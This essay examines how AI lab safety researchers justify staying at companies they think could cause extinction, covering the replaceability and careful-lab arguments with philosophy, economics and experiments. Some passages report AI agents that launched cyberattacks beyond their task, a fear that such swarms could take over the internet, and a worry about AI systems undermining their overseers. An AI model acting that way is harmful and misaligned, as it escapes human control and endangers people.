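# How safety staff at AI labs justify staying: sound reasons, self-justification and cognitive dissonance

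## The conflict between what lab safety staff believe and where they work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They employ safety staff, whose job is to reduce the risks of AI, and capabilities staff, who make the models more powerful. Some safety staff believe the technology could kill everyone but still work for the companies that build it. They mostly give one of three reasons: someone else would do the job if they left, a careful company is better than a careless one if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, or an employee can make a lab safer in ways that an outsider cannot.

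Those may be good reasons, but people under psychological pressure to find good reasons would be expected to give them too. Psychologists call that pressure cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel, and are motivated to reduce, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct. In September 2026 several Anthropic researchers publicly described the conflict, and one resigned over it.

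### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks wrote

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his thread. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and builds its own successors, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI carried on because they had never really absorbed the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

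Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied the same evening that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He later added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, but fears what comes once AI systems improve themselves. He did not resign. He had already expressed similar views in November 2025, when he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posting as evhub (2025), that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he was very worried about future ones.

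Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a similar account in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that robustly aligns them. In his experience, the more senior employees are more worried. He wrote that the labs keep going because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. The only reason he gave for working at Anthropic himself is that he hopes his safety research will lower the chance of extinction. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

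Accounts of Coxon's position vary, and the details affect how much his example can show. He worked on pretraining, so he counts as capabilities staff. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes pretraining as feeding models enormous datasets to raise their raw capability. His "three years" cover both OpenAI and Anthropic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, puts more than two of those years at OpenAI. Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* that he spent four months at Anthropic.

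Coxon's own figure of four months at Anthropic is the best one to use, because it is first-hand and fits what he told Axios, that staff must stay six months before their Anthropic equity vests and he left two months short of that. Other accounts differ. The headline of an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrongly gives his time at Anthropic alone as three years. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a post that Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised by so definite a conclusion after six weeks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats the four months but also gives a start date in July, and those cannot both be right.

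So he gave up equity that he did not yet own. Nobody has published its value, but it may have been large, since Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He kept his equity in OpenAI, which was also planning a listing. The sacrifice is decent evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right.

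The two sides in this episode agree on much about Anthropic and the danger of AI. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found the safety work earnest. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED the company was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two he knew. He did not believe it was cutting corners, but he feared that the race would force it to do so later. Marks had signed the July 2026 staff letter asking for ways to slow AI development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats Coxon's exit and Hubinger's reply as opposite verdicts on the same reasoning. That seems about right, since both men agree on the danger and the lack of a plan but differ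 on what one employee should do in the meantime.

### Why the conflict is sharper for safety staff

Safety staff do several kinds of work. Hubinger has headed Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing group, whose duties include looking for safety mistakes Anthropic itself might be making. Others study how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, or build safeguards against misuse. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

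Safety work and capabilities work overlap more than the job titles suggest. A model that reliably follows its user's intentions is safer in one respect, and it also sells better. Nolan notes that executives at both companies present this as an advantage and deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability. The plan that Marks describes, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their own successors, which requires more capable systems. A safety researcher therefore cannot rule out contributing to capabilities by pointing to a job description. Still, Coxon worked on raising capability, while Hubinger and Marks are trying to lower risk, so his resignation does not by itself show that they should resign too.

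Safety staff at AI labs often took the job because they think the danger of human extinction from AI is real, and that belief makes their position hard. A colleague on the pretraining team who thinks talk of extinction is fantasy may be mistaken, but his opinions don't conflict with his work.

If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, Hubinger's lower bound, the expected toll among about 8 billion people is 800 million deaths. A researcher who lowered that chance by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while one whose presence raised it by the same amount, perhaps by lending the company a good name or making a risky model look fit for release, would cause as many expected deaths. The belief that makes the job alarming therefore also makes it look enormously worthwhile, but the 10% figure doesn't show whether a given person raises or lowers the risk.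 It is also a personal estimate that many researchers would reject, so the calculation applies only to people who accept it.

### Three propositions, and how each argument loosens them

A safety researcher in Hubinger's position holds three beliefs:

1. The technology may cause a catastrophe.
2. My employer is building it.
3. I should not help to cause a catastrophe.

A person can hold all of these beliefs and keep the job without strict contradiction. Concluding "I should leave" requires one more assumption, that working for the company amounts to helping cause the catastrophe. Each argument for staying challenges a different part of that assumption.

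Someone who makes the replaceability argument accepts the danger and doesn't dispute what the company is doing, but she narrows the duty not to "help to cause" harm. She takes "help to cause" to mean making something more likely, and if another person would do the same work just as well, her staying doesn't make the harm more likely. Coxon had this reasoning in mind when he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

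The careful-lab argument qualifies the belief about the employer. Staff who make it accept that their company is building the technology, but they think somebody will build it anyway and that the world is safer with their company at the front than with a less scrupulous one there. If they are right, the company's work reduces the total danger, and so does helping with it. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic's staff in general, and it seems to have been part of his own when he moved there from OpenAI.

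Marks gives a different kind of reason, the inside-influence argument. A person who relies on it can concede that the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous, while holding that his own work reduces the risk by more than he could from outside. He still accepts the duty in full but denies that his job breaches it.

None of the three involves denying that the technology is dangerous. Sceptics like Marcus can resolve the conflict that way, since he thinks that AI will not exterminate humanity and that the warnings have mainly made the labs richer. Hubinger's follow-up does place the danger in future systems rather than present ones. Someone who believes this can reasonably stay for now, but a year later may still believe that the danger lies in the next system.

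All three arguments depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can't observe that alternative, whether it is what a replacement would have done in their job or what they might have prevented by staying. With so little evidence, their preferences can easily influence their conclusions.

The scheme also doesn't cover part of Coxon's complaint. He called it a hubristic gamble to enter the "endgame" from inside a private company. That objection concerns who may impose such a risk on everyone else, and it would apply even if Anthropic were the most careful developer imaginable and none of its safety researchers could be replaced. The three arguments will also seem irrelevant to anyone who understands the duty as a ban on taking part, whatever the consequences.

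### Justification, explanation and rationalization

Someone who asks why Hubinger stays may want a justification or an explanation. A justification is a consideration that, if true, makes staying the right choice or at least a reasonable one. An explanation is whatever led him to stay, which might include conviction, habit, money, friends at work or an interesting problem. A rationalization is a reason that did not lead to a choice but that a person comes up with afterward to defend it.

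Marks's post shows how easily the question of why developers continue is confused with the question of whether they should. He attributes their continuing to "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief about the race. Commercial incentives explain the conduct, but no one would offer them as a reason why risking extinction is acceptable. The belief about the race may help motivate people and, if the rivals really are less responsible, may also count in favour of continuing. Most of the dispute about lab staff concerns beliefs that, like this one, could both explain and justify the conduct. Marcus writes that many at the labs "have come up with justifications" for continuing, which is in effect a charge of rationalization. That charge is about where the reasons came from, and showing that they are bad would take a separate argument.

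A reason for staying can be both comforting and true. A researcher might join a lab for the salary, hear in her second month that the company lowers the risk from AI by being more careful than its rivals, and adopt that argument with relief. She is rationalizing, but the argument may still be true, because that depends on the companies and not on why she believes it. A person can also act on a reason sincerely, make real sacrifices for it, and be wrong about the world.

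The same holds for those who leave. Leaving can bring a clear conscience, public admiration and relief from inner conflict. Coxon's view that no company can build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown may have led him to leave, or he may have become more convinced of it once he wanted to leave. We can't tell which from the thread alone, and the answer wouldn't affect whether his view is correct.

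A rationalization comes after the choice, so dates are useful evidence. Carlsmith published his reasons about two weeks before he started at Anthropic, so the experience of working there cannot have produced them, though he may have arrived at them after deciding to accept the offer. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hubinger writes that he thinks Anthropic is very good, but that he works there and readers should take that as they will. Readers can then discount his opinion, although they still don't know by how much.

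### How little anyone has measured

Nearly all the evidence about what lab staff think is testimony from people who chose to speak, and they are unlikely to be typical. Employees who feel no conflict have little to post about, and those most troubled may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Carlsmith spoke only for himself in his essay, but he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. Lichtenberg cautions that agreement in the replies to Coxon can look wider than it is, because people tend to endorse a claim once many others visibly have.

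The available numbers concern opinions about risk. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. The survey covered the whole field rather than frontier lab staff, and it did not ask respondents how they reconciled their answers with their work. The closest thing to a first-hand report of dissonance may come from Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and resigned in February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, which Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern ...", but he did not explain what he had seen.

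Nobody in the public argument over these resignations has drawn on a systematic study of dissonance among lab staff, and one may not exist. A useful study would record people's estimates of the risk and of their own influence before they accept a lab job and again some years later, and compare them with the estimates of people who turned down similar offers. If the job itself changes beliefs, the two groups' estimates should diverge over time. The statements of September 2026 suggest which beliefs to examine. Hubinger and Marks have not eased the conflict by playing down the danger, so if dissonance has shaped their thinking, it has more probably affected beliefs that are harder to check: what their rivals would do, who would replace them, and how much difference they make.

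## The argument that anyone who leaves will be replaced

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work, which underlies much of modern AI. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton called this argument an excuse, but he didn't say it was false. He is an odd person to use it, since pioneers work where few others do. Somebody else would probably have reached the same ideas eventually, in which case Hinton's work made them arrive sooner. That difference in timing matters a good deal to anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare for AI.

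A lab employee who makes the replaceability argument reasons roughly like this:

1. If I leave, the company will hire someone else to do my work.
2. That person will do it about as well and about as soon.
3. So the company will build the same systems at the same time whether I stay or go.
4. The harm my work leads to makes it wrong only if there would be less harm without me.
5. So the harm these systems may do is no reason for me to leave.

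People can accept the argument's factual claims about hiring and quality but reject its moral principle about what makes work wrong. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him, just as it would not excuse a murderer.

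The conclusion only removes one objection to staying. A safety researcher who relies on it still needs a reason to stay, such as the good she does in the job.

### George the chemist and Glover's scientist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published an example that philosophers still debate. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research along faster.

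This gives George a better case for accepting than he would have if his rival were only his equal. If the older chemist is right, George will reduce the harm by taking the job and doing it without zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, should therefore tell him to take it, and Williams thought the answer was obvious on their view. He objected that they leave out something many people care about, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of another man's plans.

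A safety researcher who thinks a less worried person would take her post is in a position like George's, but with less certainty and more choice. The older chemist knows who would take the job if George refused and what that person is like, while hardly any lab employee knows this about their own replacement. Williams himself conceded that such examples can arbitrarily exclude alternatives, and a researcher whom a frontier lab wants to hire will often have other offers.

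Two years later Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, devoted a paper to the excuse, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). His main example is again a scientist, who takes a job developing chemical weapons while admitting that it would be better if his country did no such research. Glover saw that the same defence would excuse hired killers and torturers, since someone else is always willing to do the work. But he thought it was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, a view he was sympathetic to. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, he accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

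Glover was stricter about a related excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any of them. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. So an engineer at a lab with thousands of employees can't excuse himself on the grounds that his share is tiny, and has to show that someone else would have made the same contribution in his place.

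People often answer the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this reply failed. He argued that a fair description of the scientist's act must mention that someone equally qualified is waiting to take the job, and that if everyone in exactly that situation accepted, the result would be no worse than before.

Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for useful work, whereas the applicant he would have displaced may not care whether his own work is useful. A refusal on principle may also lower the field's standing among colleagues, while a rejected applicant will only complain about the job market. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also worried that someone who takes the job planning to work slowly must constantly deceive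 others, and that the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He called effects that feed on themselves spirals, and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales.

Glover admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little prospect of another job might still have a good case for accepting the one on offer. But Coxon's resignation, unlike most departures from AI labs, set off a public exchange with Hubinger and Marks, and Anthropic can't undo that by hiring another pretraining researcher.

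The Pomona notes also describe a worry from the end of Glover's paper. Even if the excuse is sometimes sound, things might go badly if people generally accepted it, because they would use specious versions to rationalize terrible behaviour.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, turned this reasoning into career advice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, founded in 2012, gave the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another doctor would probably have filled her post and saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours used this to argue for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Another banker would have done much of the same work, but probably wouldn't have donated 30% of his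 income.

In 2015 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, revised the organisation's advice and apologised. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) describes two common mistakes: ignoring the harm you would do in a job because someone else would do it otherwise, and ignoring the good for the same reason. Todd replied that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and that nobody knows how much smaller. Even if it is half as large, a person who takes a very harmful job still does great harm.

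He argued that replacement is often incomplete because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, its first choice may be much better than the next candidate, and whoever takes the job gives up some other work to do it. He added that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming someone even if another person is about to do so, for example shooting a man just before a hitman does.

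In a comment under Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd denies that 80,000 Hours ever said a harmful career has a net direct impact of zero. In the apology he concedes more, admitting that in its early days 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd knew better, because he had written a master's thesis in 2012 on how uncertain and variable replaceability is. He says the full account was hard to spell out, so the simple one spread. If that can happen at an organisation that studies careers, it can presumably happen in conversation among staff at an AI lab.

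### What one departure does to employment

In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for 80,000 Hours, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) used textbook supply and demand to work out how many jobs are created when one more person is willing to do a kind of work. The same reasoning in reverse gives the effect of someone leaving.

When one person leaves a field, employers compete for slightly fewer workers and pay rises slightly. The higher pay draws some people in and makes employers give up some posts. The size of each effect depends on the supply elasticity, S, and the demand elasticity, D. When pay rises by 1%, the number of willing workers rises by S% and the number of workers that employers want falls by D%.

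Suppose N people work in the field and pay rises by a fraction x. Then S × x × N people come in and employers give up D × x × N posts. Together these must close a gap of one worker:

S × x × N + D × x × N = 1, so x × N = 1/(D + S)

Employment falls by the number of posts that employers give up, which is D × x × N, or **D/(D + S)**.

If there are 1,000 workers and the elasticities of labour supply and demand are both 1, one departure raises pay by 0.05%, which draws in half a worker and eliminates half a post. Averaged over many departures, each one therefore reduces the workforce by half a worker. Most have no visible effect, but occasionally a company that was already short of people drops a project.

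| Demand elasticity (D) | Supply elasticity (S) | Workers removed by one departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (employers want a fixed number of workers) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 (nobody else can or will do the work) | 1 |

Economists have few good estimates of these elasticities for particular occupations. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how many more nurses a hospital attracts when it raises pay. One estimates the supply elasticity at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If the demand elasticity were 1, a nurse's departure would reduce the number of nurses employed by 0.2 to 0.4 under the first estimate and by 0.9 under the second. In his comment under Kuhn's post, Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

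Hiring at frontier labs may not work like an ordinary job market. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected a figure below a half where workers' skills transfer easily between industries, as in banking, and above a half where people strongly want to work in that particular field. He thought the model fails for very specialised jobs. Some employers hire every good enough candidate and still have vacancies, so each person who joins or leaves changes the number of staff by close to one. But if a lab has a fixed number of posts and a queue of qualified applicants, one departure hardly changes the number of staff. The same lab could well have a queue of software engineers and too few specialists to fill its posts.

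The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. If Anthropic fills a vacancy with a researcher from OpenAI, then OpenAI has a vacancy, and the total amount of AI research has not yet recovered. Even if an employee is right that "they would replace me within a month", the field may still have one fewer researcher. Someone who fears what the whole field is building should care about that wider effect.

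### The quality gap and the replacement's other job

The effect of leaving depends on how well people work and what else they could be doing, as well as on the number of workers. Suppose an engineer's work adds 10 units of risk and his replacement's would add 9. Suppose also that whichever of them doesn't have the job does something harmless. If the company is certain to fill the post, the engineer adds only 1 unit by staying. If there is an even chance that it goes unfilled, he adds 5.5 on average.

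Now suppose the company is certain to fill the post, but with someone who would otherwise have done safety research that removes 4 units of risk. Hiring her makes the world 13 units worse off, the 9 she adds plus the 4 she no longer removes. The engineer's staying then lowers the risk by 3 units, because it leaves her where she is. In general, the effect of staying is

a − e − r × (b − c)

where a is what a person does in the job, e is what he would do elsewhere, r is the chance that someone fills the post, b is what the replacement would do in it, and c is what the replacement would otherwise have done. The replaceability argument in its simple form assumes that r is 1, that a equals b, and that e equals c. Few people who use the argument have estimated any of the five.

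If the stakes are as high as many safety staff believe, even someone who is easily replaced can't ignore the share of harm that wouldn't have happened without them. An extra hundredth of a percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Even if 99% of that increase would have happened anyway, the person who stays is still responsible for 8,000 of those expected deaths.

### Replaceable for harm, irreplaceable for good

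A safety researcher who makes the replaceability argument usually claims that someone else would have made her contribution to the company's progress, but that nobody else would have done her safety work. Both claims can be true if safety skill is scarce and capabilities skill is plentiful, though the combination looks suspiciously convenient. Suppose she spends one day a week fixing training code, which hundreds of applicants could do, and four days on detecting deception in models, which very few people do well. If she leaves, somebody will fix the code, but the research on deception may stop.

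The two claims conflict when the same skill produces both safety and commercial benefits, as it does in work on making models follow instructions. If nobody else would have found a researcher's method for another year, she brought forward its commercial benefit by a year along with its safety benefit. Reputation creates the same conflict. A famous safety researcher makes a lab look responsible by working there, whether or not the lab deserves the credit, and an unknown successor couldn't do that.

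People skilled in capabilities work aren't always plentiful, either. A lab that offers one particular researcher an enormous salary evidently doesn't think the next applicant is as good. Todd's rule of thumb was that someone who is a good fit for a job is probably not especially replaceable in it. An engineer who is proud of beating several hundred other candidates can't consistently call himself interchangeable with them when asked about the harm his work might do. Todd suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and the answer is a better guide than your own guess.

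People who leave can make the opposite mistake, because they may believe that their departure slows the company down and that the safety team will manage well without them. The second belief hardly applies to Coxon, who had no safety post to leave. A departing safety researcher who holds both beliefs should make the same estimates as a colleague who stays.

### Experiments on the replacement excuse

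Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else would do the harm anyway. The best-known experiment, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, offered people money to let a mouse die. The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) explains that the mice were healthy but surplus to laboratory needs, and would all have died without the study. Some participants decided alone, while others bargained as buyers and sellers, and a mouse died whenever they agreed a trade. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 for the mouse's death, compared with 75.9% in a market. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that the market made little difference when the traders stood to lose a coupon instead of a mouse.

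Falk and Szech's mouse experiment is weak evidence about replacement, however. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) point out in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that each trader could make only one trade, so a refusal could save a mouse. They also note that Falk and Szech compared a single private decision with repeated decisions in a market. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had participants make both kinds of decision repeatedly, the difference disappeared.

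Falk and colleagues later designed an experiment to study this excuse. Of the 252 participants, mostly undergraduates, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. A member's choice was "pivotal", meaning it affected whether the mice lived, only if the other seven all refused.

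Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, where every mouse died. The statistical evidence for this difference is only moderately strong (p = 0.04), but participants' beliefs support the explanation, since the less likely they thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money. Falk and colleagues estimated that 13.6% of participants would refuse the money whatever they believed about the others.

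Participants, if anything, underestimated how replaceable they were. If 58.6% of people take the money, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%, but the typical participant put it at around 10%. Still, each participant could use being replaceable as an excuse only because others were willing to take the money, and if all eight had refused, eight mice would have been saved.

In another experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Groups again behaved more selfishly than individuals, and the effect grew when people played a second time. When people chose one after another, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier person had taken it. Joining a lab today is more like choosing in sequence than choosing simultaneously, because the work is already under way.

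Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in markets where five buyers and five sellers traded for money. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines, according to Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), an earlier version of the paper. In one market each person could trade one unit, in another three, and in a third each person could supply or buy everything, so one person's refusal would not stop a trade. The share of participants who attempted trades that earned almost nothing and did comparatively large harm was 16% in the one-unit market, 32% in the three-unit market and 83% in the third.

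A few ruthless traders could in principle have produced the high volume of trade by themselves. To check, the experimenters filled a market with people of similar, middling moral preferences and told them that the others were like them. Trade was just as heavy. The experimenters also showed some traders information from earlier sessions that made others seem more active, and those traders became more active themselves. This is the best evidence in these studies that believing oneself replaceable changes behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

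### Whether a clear norm restrains the excuse

Experiments disagree about whether moral norms stop people from using this excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) found that people did not use it where a social norm condemned the selfish act, and were more inclined to use it where no such norm existed. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) claim only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Participants in the vaccine experiment had a norm against trading, which they judged about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but they still traded where nobody's refusal made a difference.

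Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, examined this disagreement in a representative sample of 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences, either a payment to them or a donation to a climate charity. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. The share choosing the flight was 5.5 percentage points higher among them than in a control group. The same argument raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though that result is statistically weak. It had no significant effect on a choice between apples. These results are preliminary.

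Other participants read that if they didn't take the flight, the seat might stay empty. This "waste" excuse worked better, adding 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the shirt and 7.9 for the apples. People became more willing to fly whether they read that someone would take their place or that nobody would. A researcher combines the same two contradictory thoughts when she says that others would do her harmful work and that her useful work would go undone. She may have good evidence for each, as in the case of the scarce safety skill, but the German results suggest that either thought would have appealed to her even without that evidence.

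### From students to lab staff

Most of these experiments used students or small sums, and nobody has run one on lab staff. A participant might give up €10, while a researcher who resigns may lose a fortune in equity, along with colleagues and work she loves. The possible harm is also far larger, which should make her less willing to use the excuse that she would be replaced. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so we can't use the 12.6-point gap between groups and individuals in the mouse experiment to estimate how many people at Anthropic stay because they feel replaceable.

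Labs also differ from the mouse experiment in ways that could weaken the effect. The experimenters paid people in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. Lab staff know one another, argue about these questions for years and can act together, as the signatories of the July 2026 staff letter did, which undermines the assumption that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. A lab that loses one specialist can look for another, but if thirty resign in the same month, it may not find thirty more, and then replaceability is not much of an excuse for any of them to stay.

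As far as the results show, most participants did not deceive themselves either. In the group experiment, refusing would almost certainly have saved nothing, and someone who cares only about consequences should take that into account. The studies do establish that many ordinary people will act against their own moral judgment for very little money when they think the outcome is out of their hands. The evidence of distorted belief is weaker, but more worrying for anyone who relies on the argument. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost a third of subjects paid to make their own choices less likely to decide the outcome, as if they wanted the excuse. In their own study, participants who had traded in the multi-unit markets also judged their fellow traders' morals too harshly. They took trading as a sign of character, even in people who would have behaved better on their own.

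Something similar could happen at a lab. An engineer sees hundreds of colleagues keep working and concludes that none of them would refuse, while many of them conclude the same about him.

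## The argument that a careful lab is better than a less careful one

George's best reason for taking the weapons job was that the chemist who would otherwise get it was worse. The careful-lab argument applies the same reasoning to a company. People who make it must believe that their rivals would do the job worse and that competing with those rivals doesn't increase the danger, but they needn't believe that anyone is interchangeable.

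### Amodei's case, from the founding to November 2026

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all. He came to think that the chance of disaster depended on how developers train, test and restrain their models, although some people spoke of it as fixed. He also came to think that a company that did these things well could leave the world safer than if it had never existed.

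Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that competitors can adopt, and its responsible practices attract recruits, which gives competitors a reason to copy them. When new hires tell Amodei that they came because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He recalls that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care.

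Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, but Coxon attributed a similar view to Anthropic's staff. A company that leads by example has less need to rush than one that must be first, because it only has to be close enough to the front for others to notice. Amodei says a company that is behind still has some influence on others, though less. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

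Amodei's policy views changed quickly during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's odds good and recommended limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appeared. By June he wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: since the summer, AI systems had greatly sped up the building of their successors, and a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

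He proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His November essay adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

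### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith is much more pessimistic, but he still went to work for Amodei. When he announced his move in November 2025, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important role in that outcome, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

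He thinks nobody has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could, and it left him more pessimistic. The plan relies on aligning a superintelligence turning out not to require rapid scientific advances, which would be lucky, or on getting AI systems to solve the problem. In the second case, developers must have weaker AI systems do the science at great speed, while struggling to check the work of systems that may be undermining them. They also can't proceed by trial and error, because the kind of failure that matters could leave no chance to try again.

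Carlsmith also disagrees with Amodei about the benefits. He takes the medical and economic gains seriously but doesn't think they justify the present risk. He writes that even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years. He therefore thinks the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. A clear remedy in principle is capability restraint, his term for limiting or halting the growth of AI capabilities, by one company or by agreement among many. He wants it to last until researchers understand far better how to build superintelligence safely, and he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let Anthropic or any other company try to build it now.

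He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't conclude that it should shut down on its own in the world as it is, let alone that safety researchers should refuse to work there. The company can study frightening behaviour in the most capable models and publish the results, set standards for the industry, support regulation and pauses, and raise the alarm with some authority. He is wary of counting on it to do any of this when doing so would cripple it commercially. When he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it, but he adds that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

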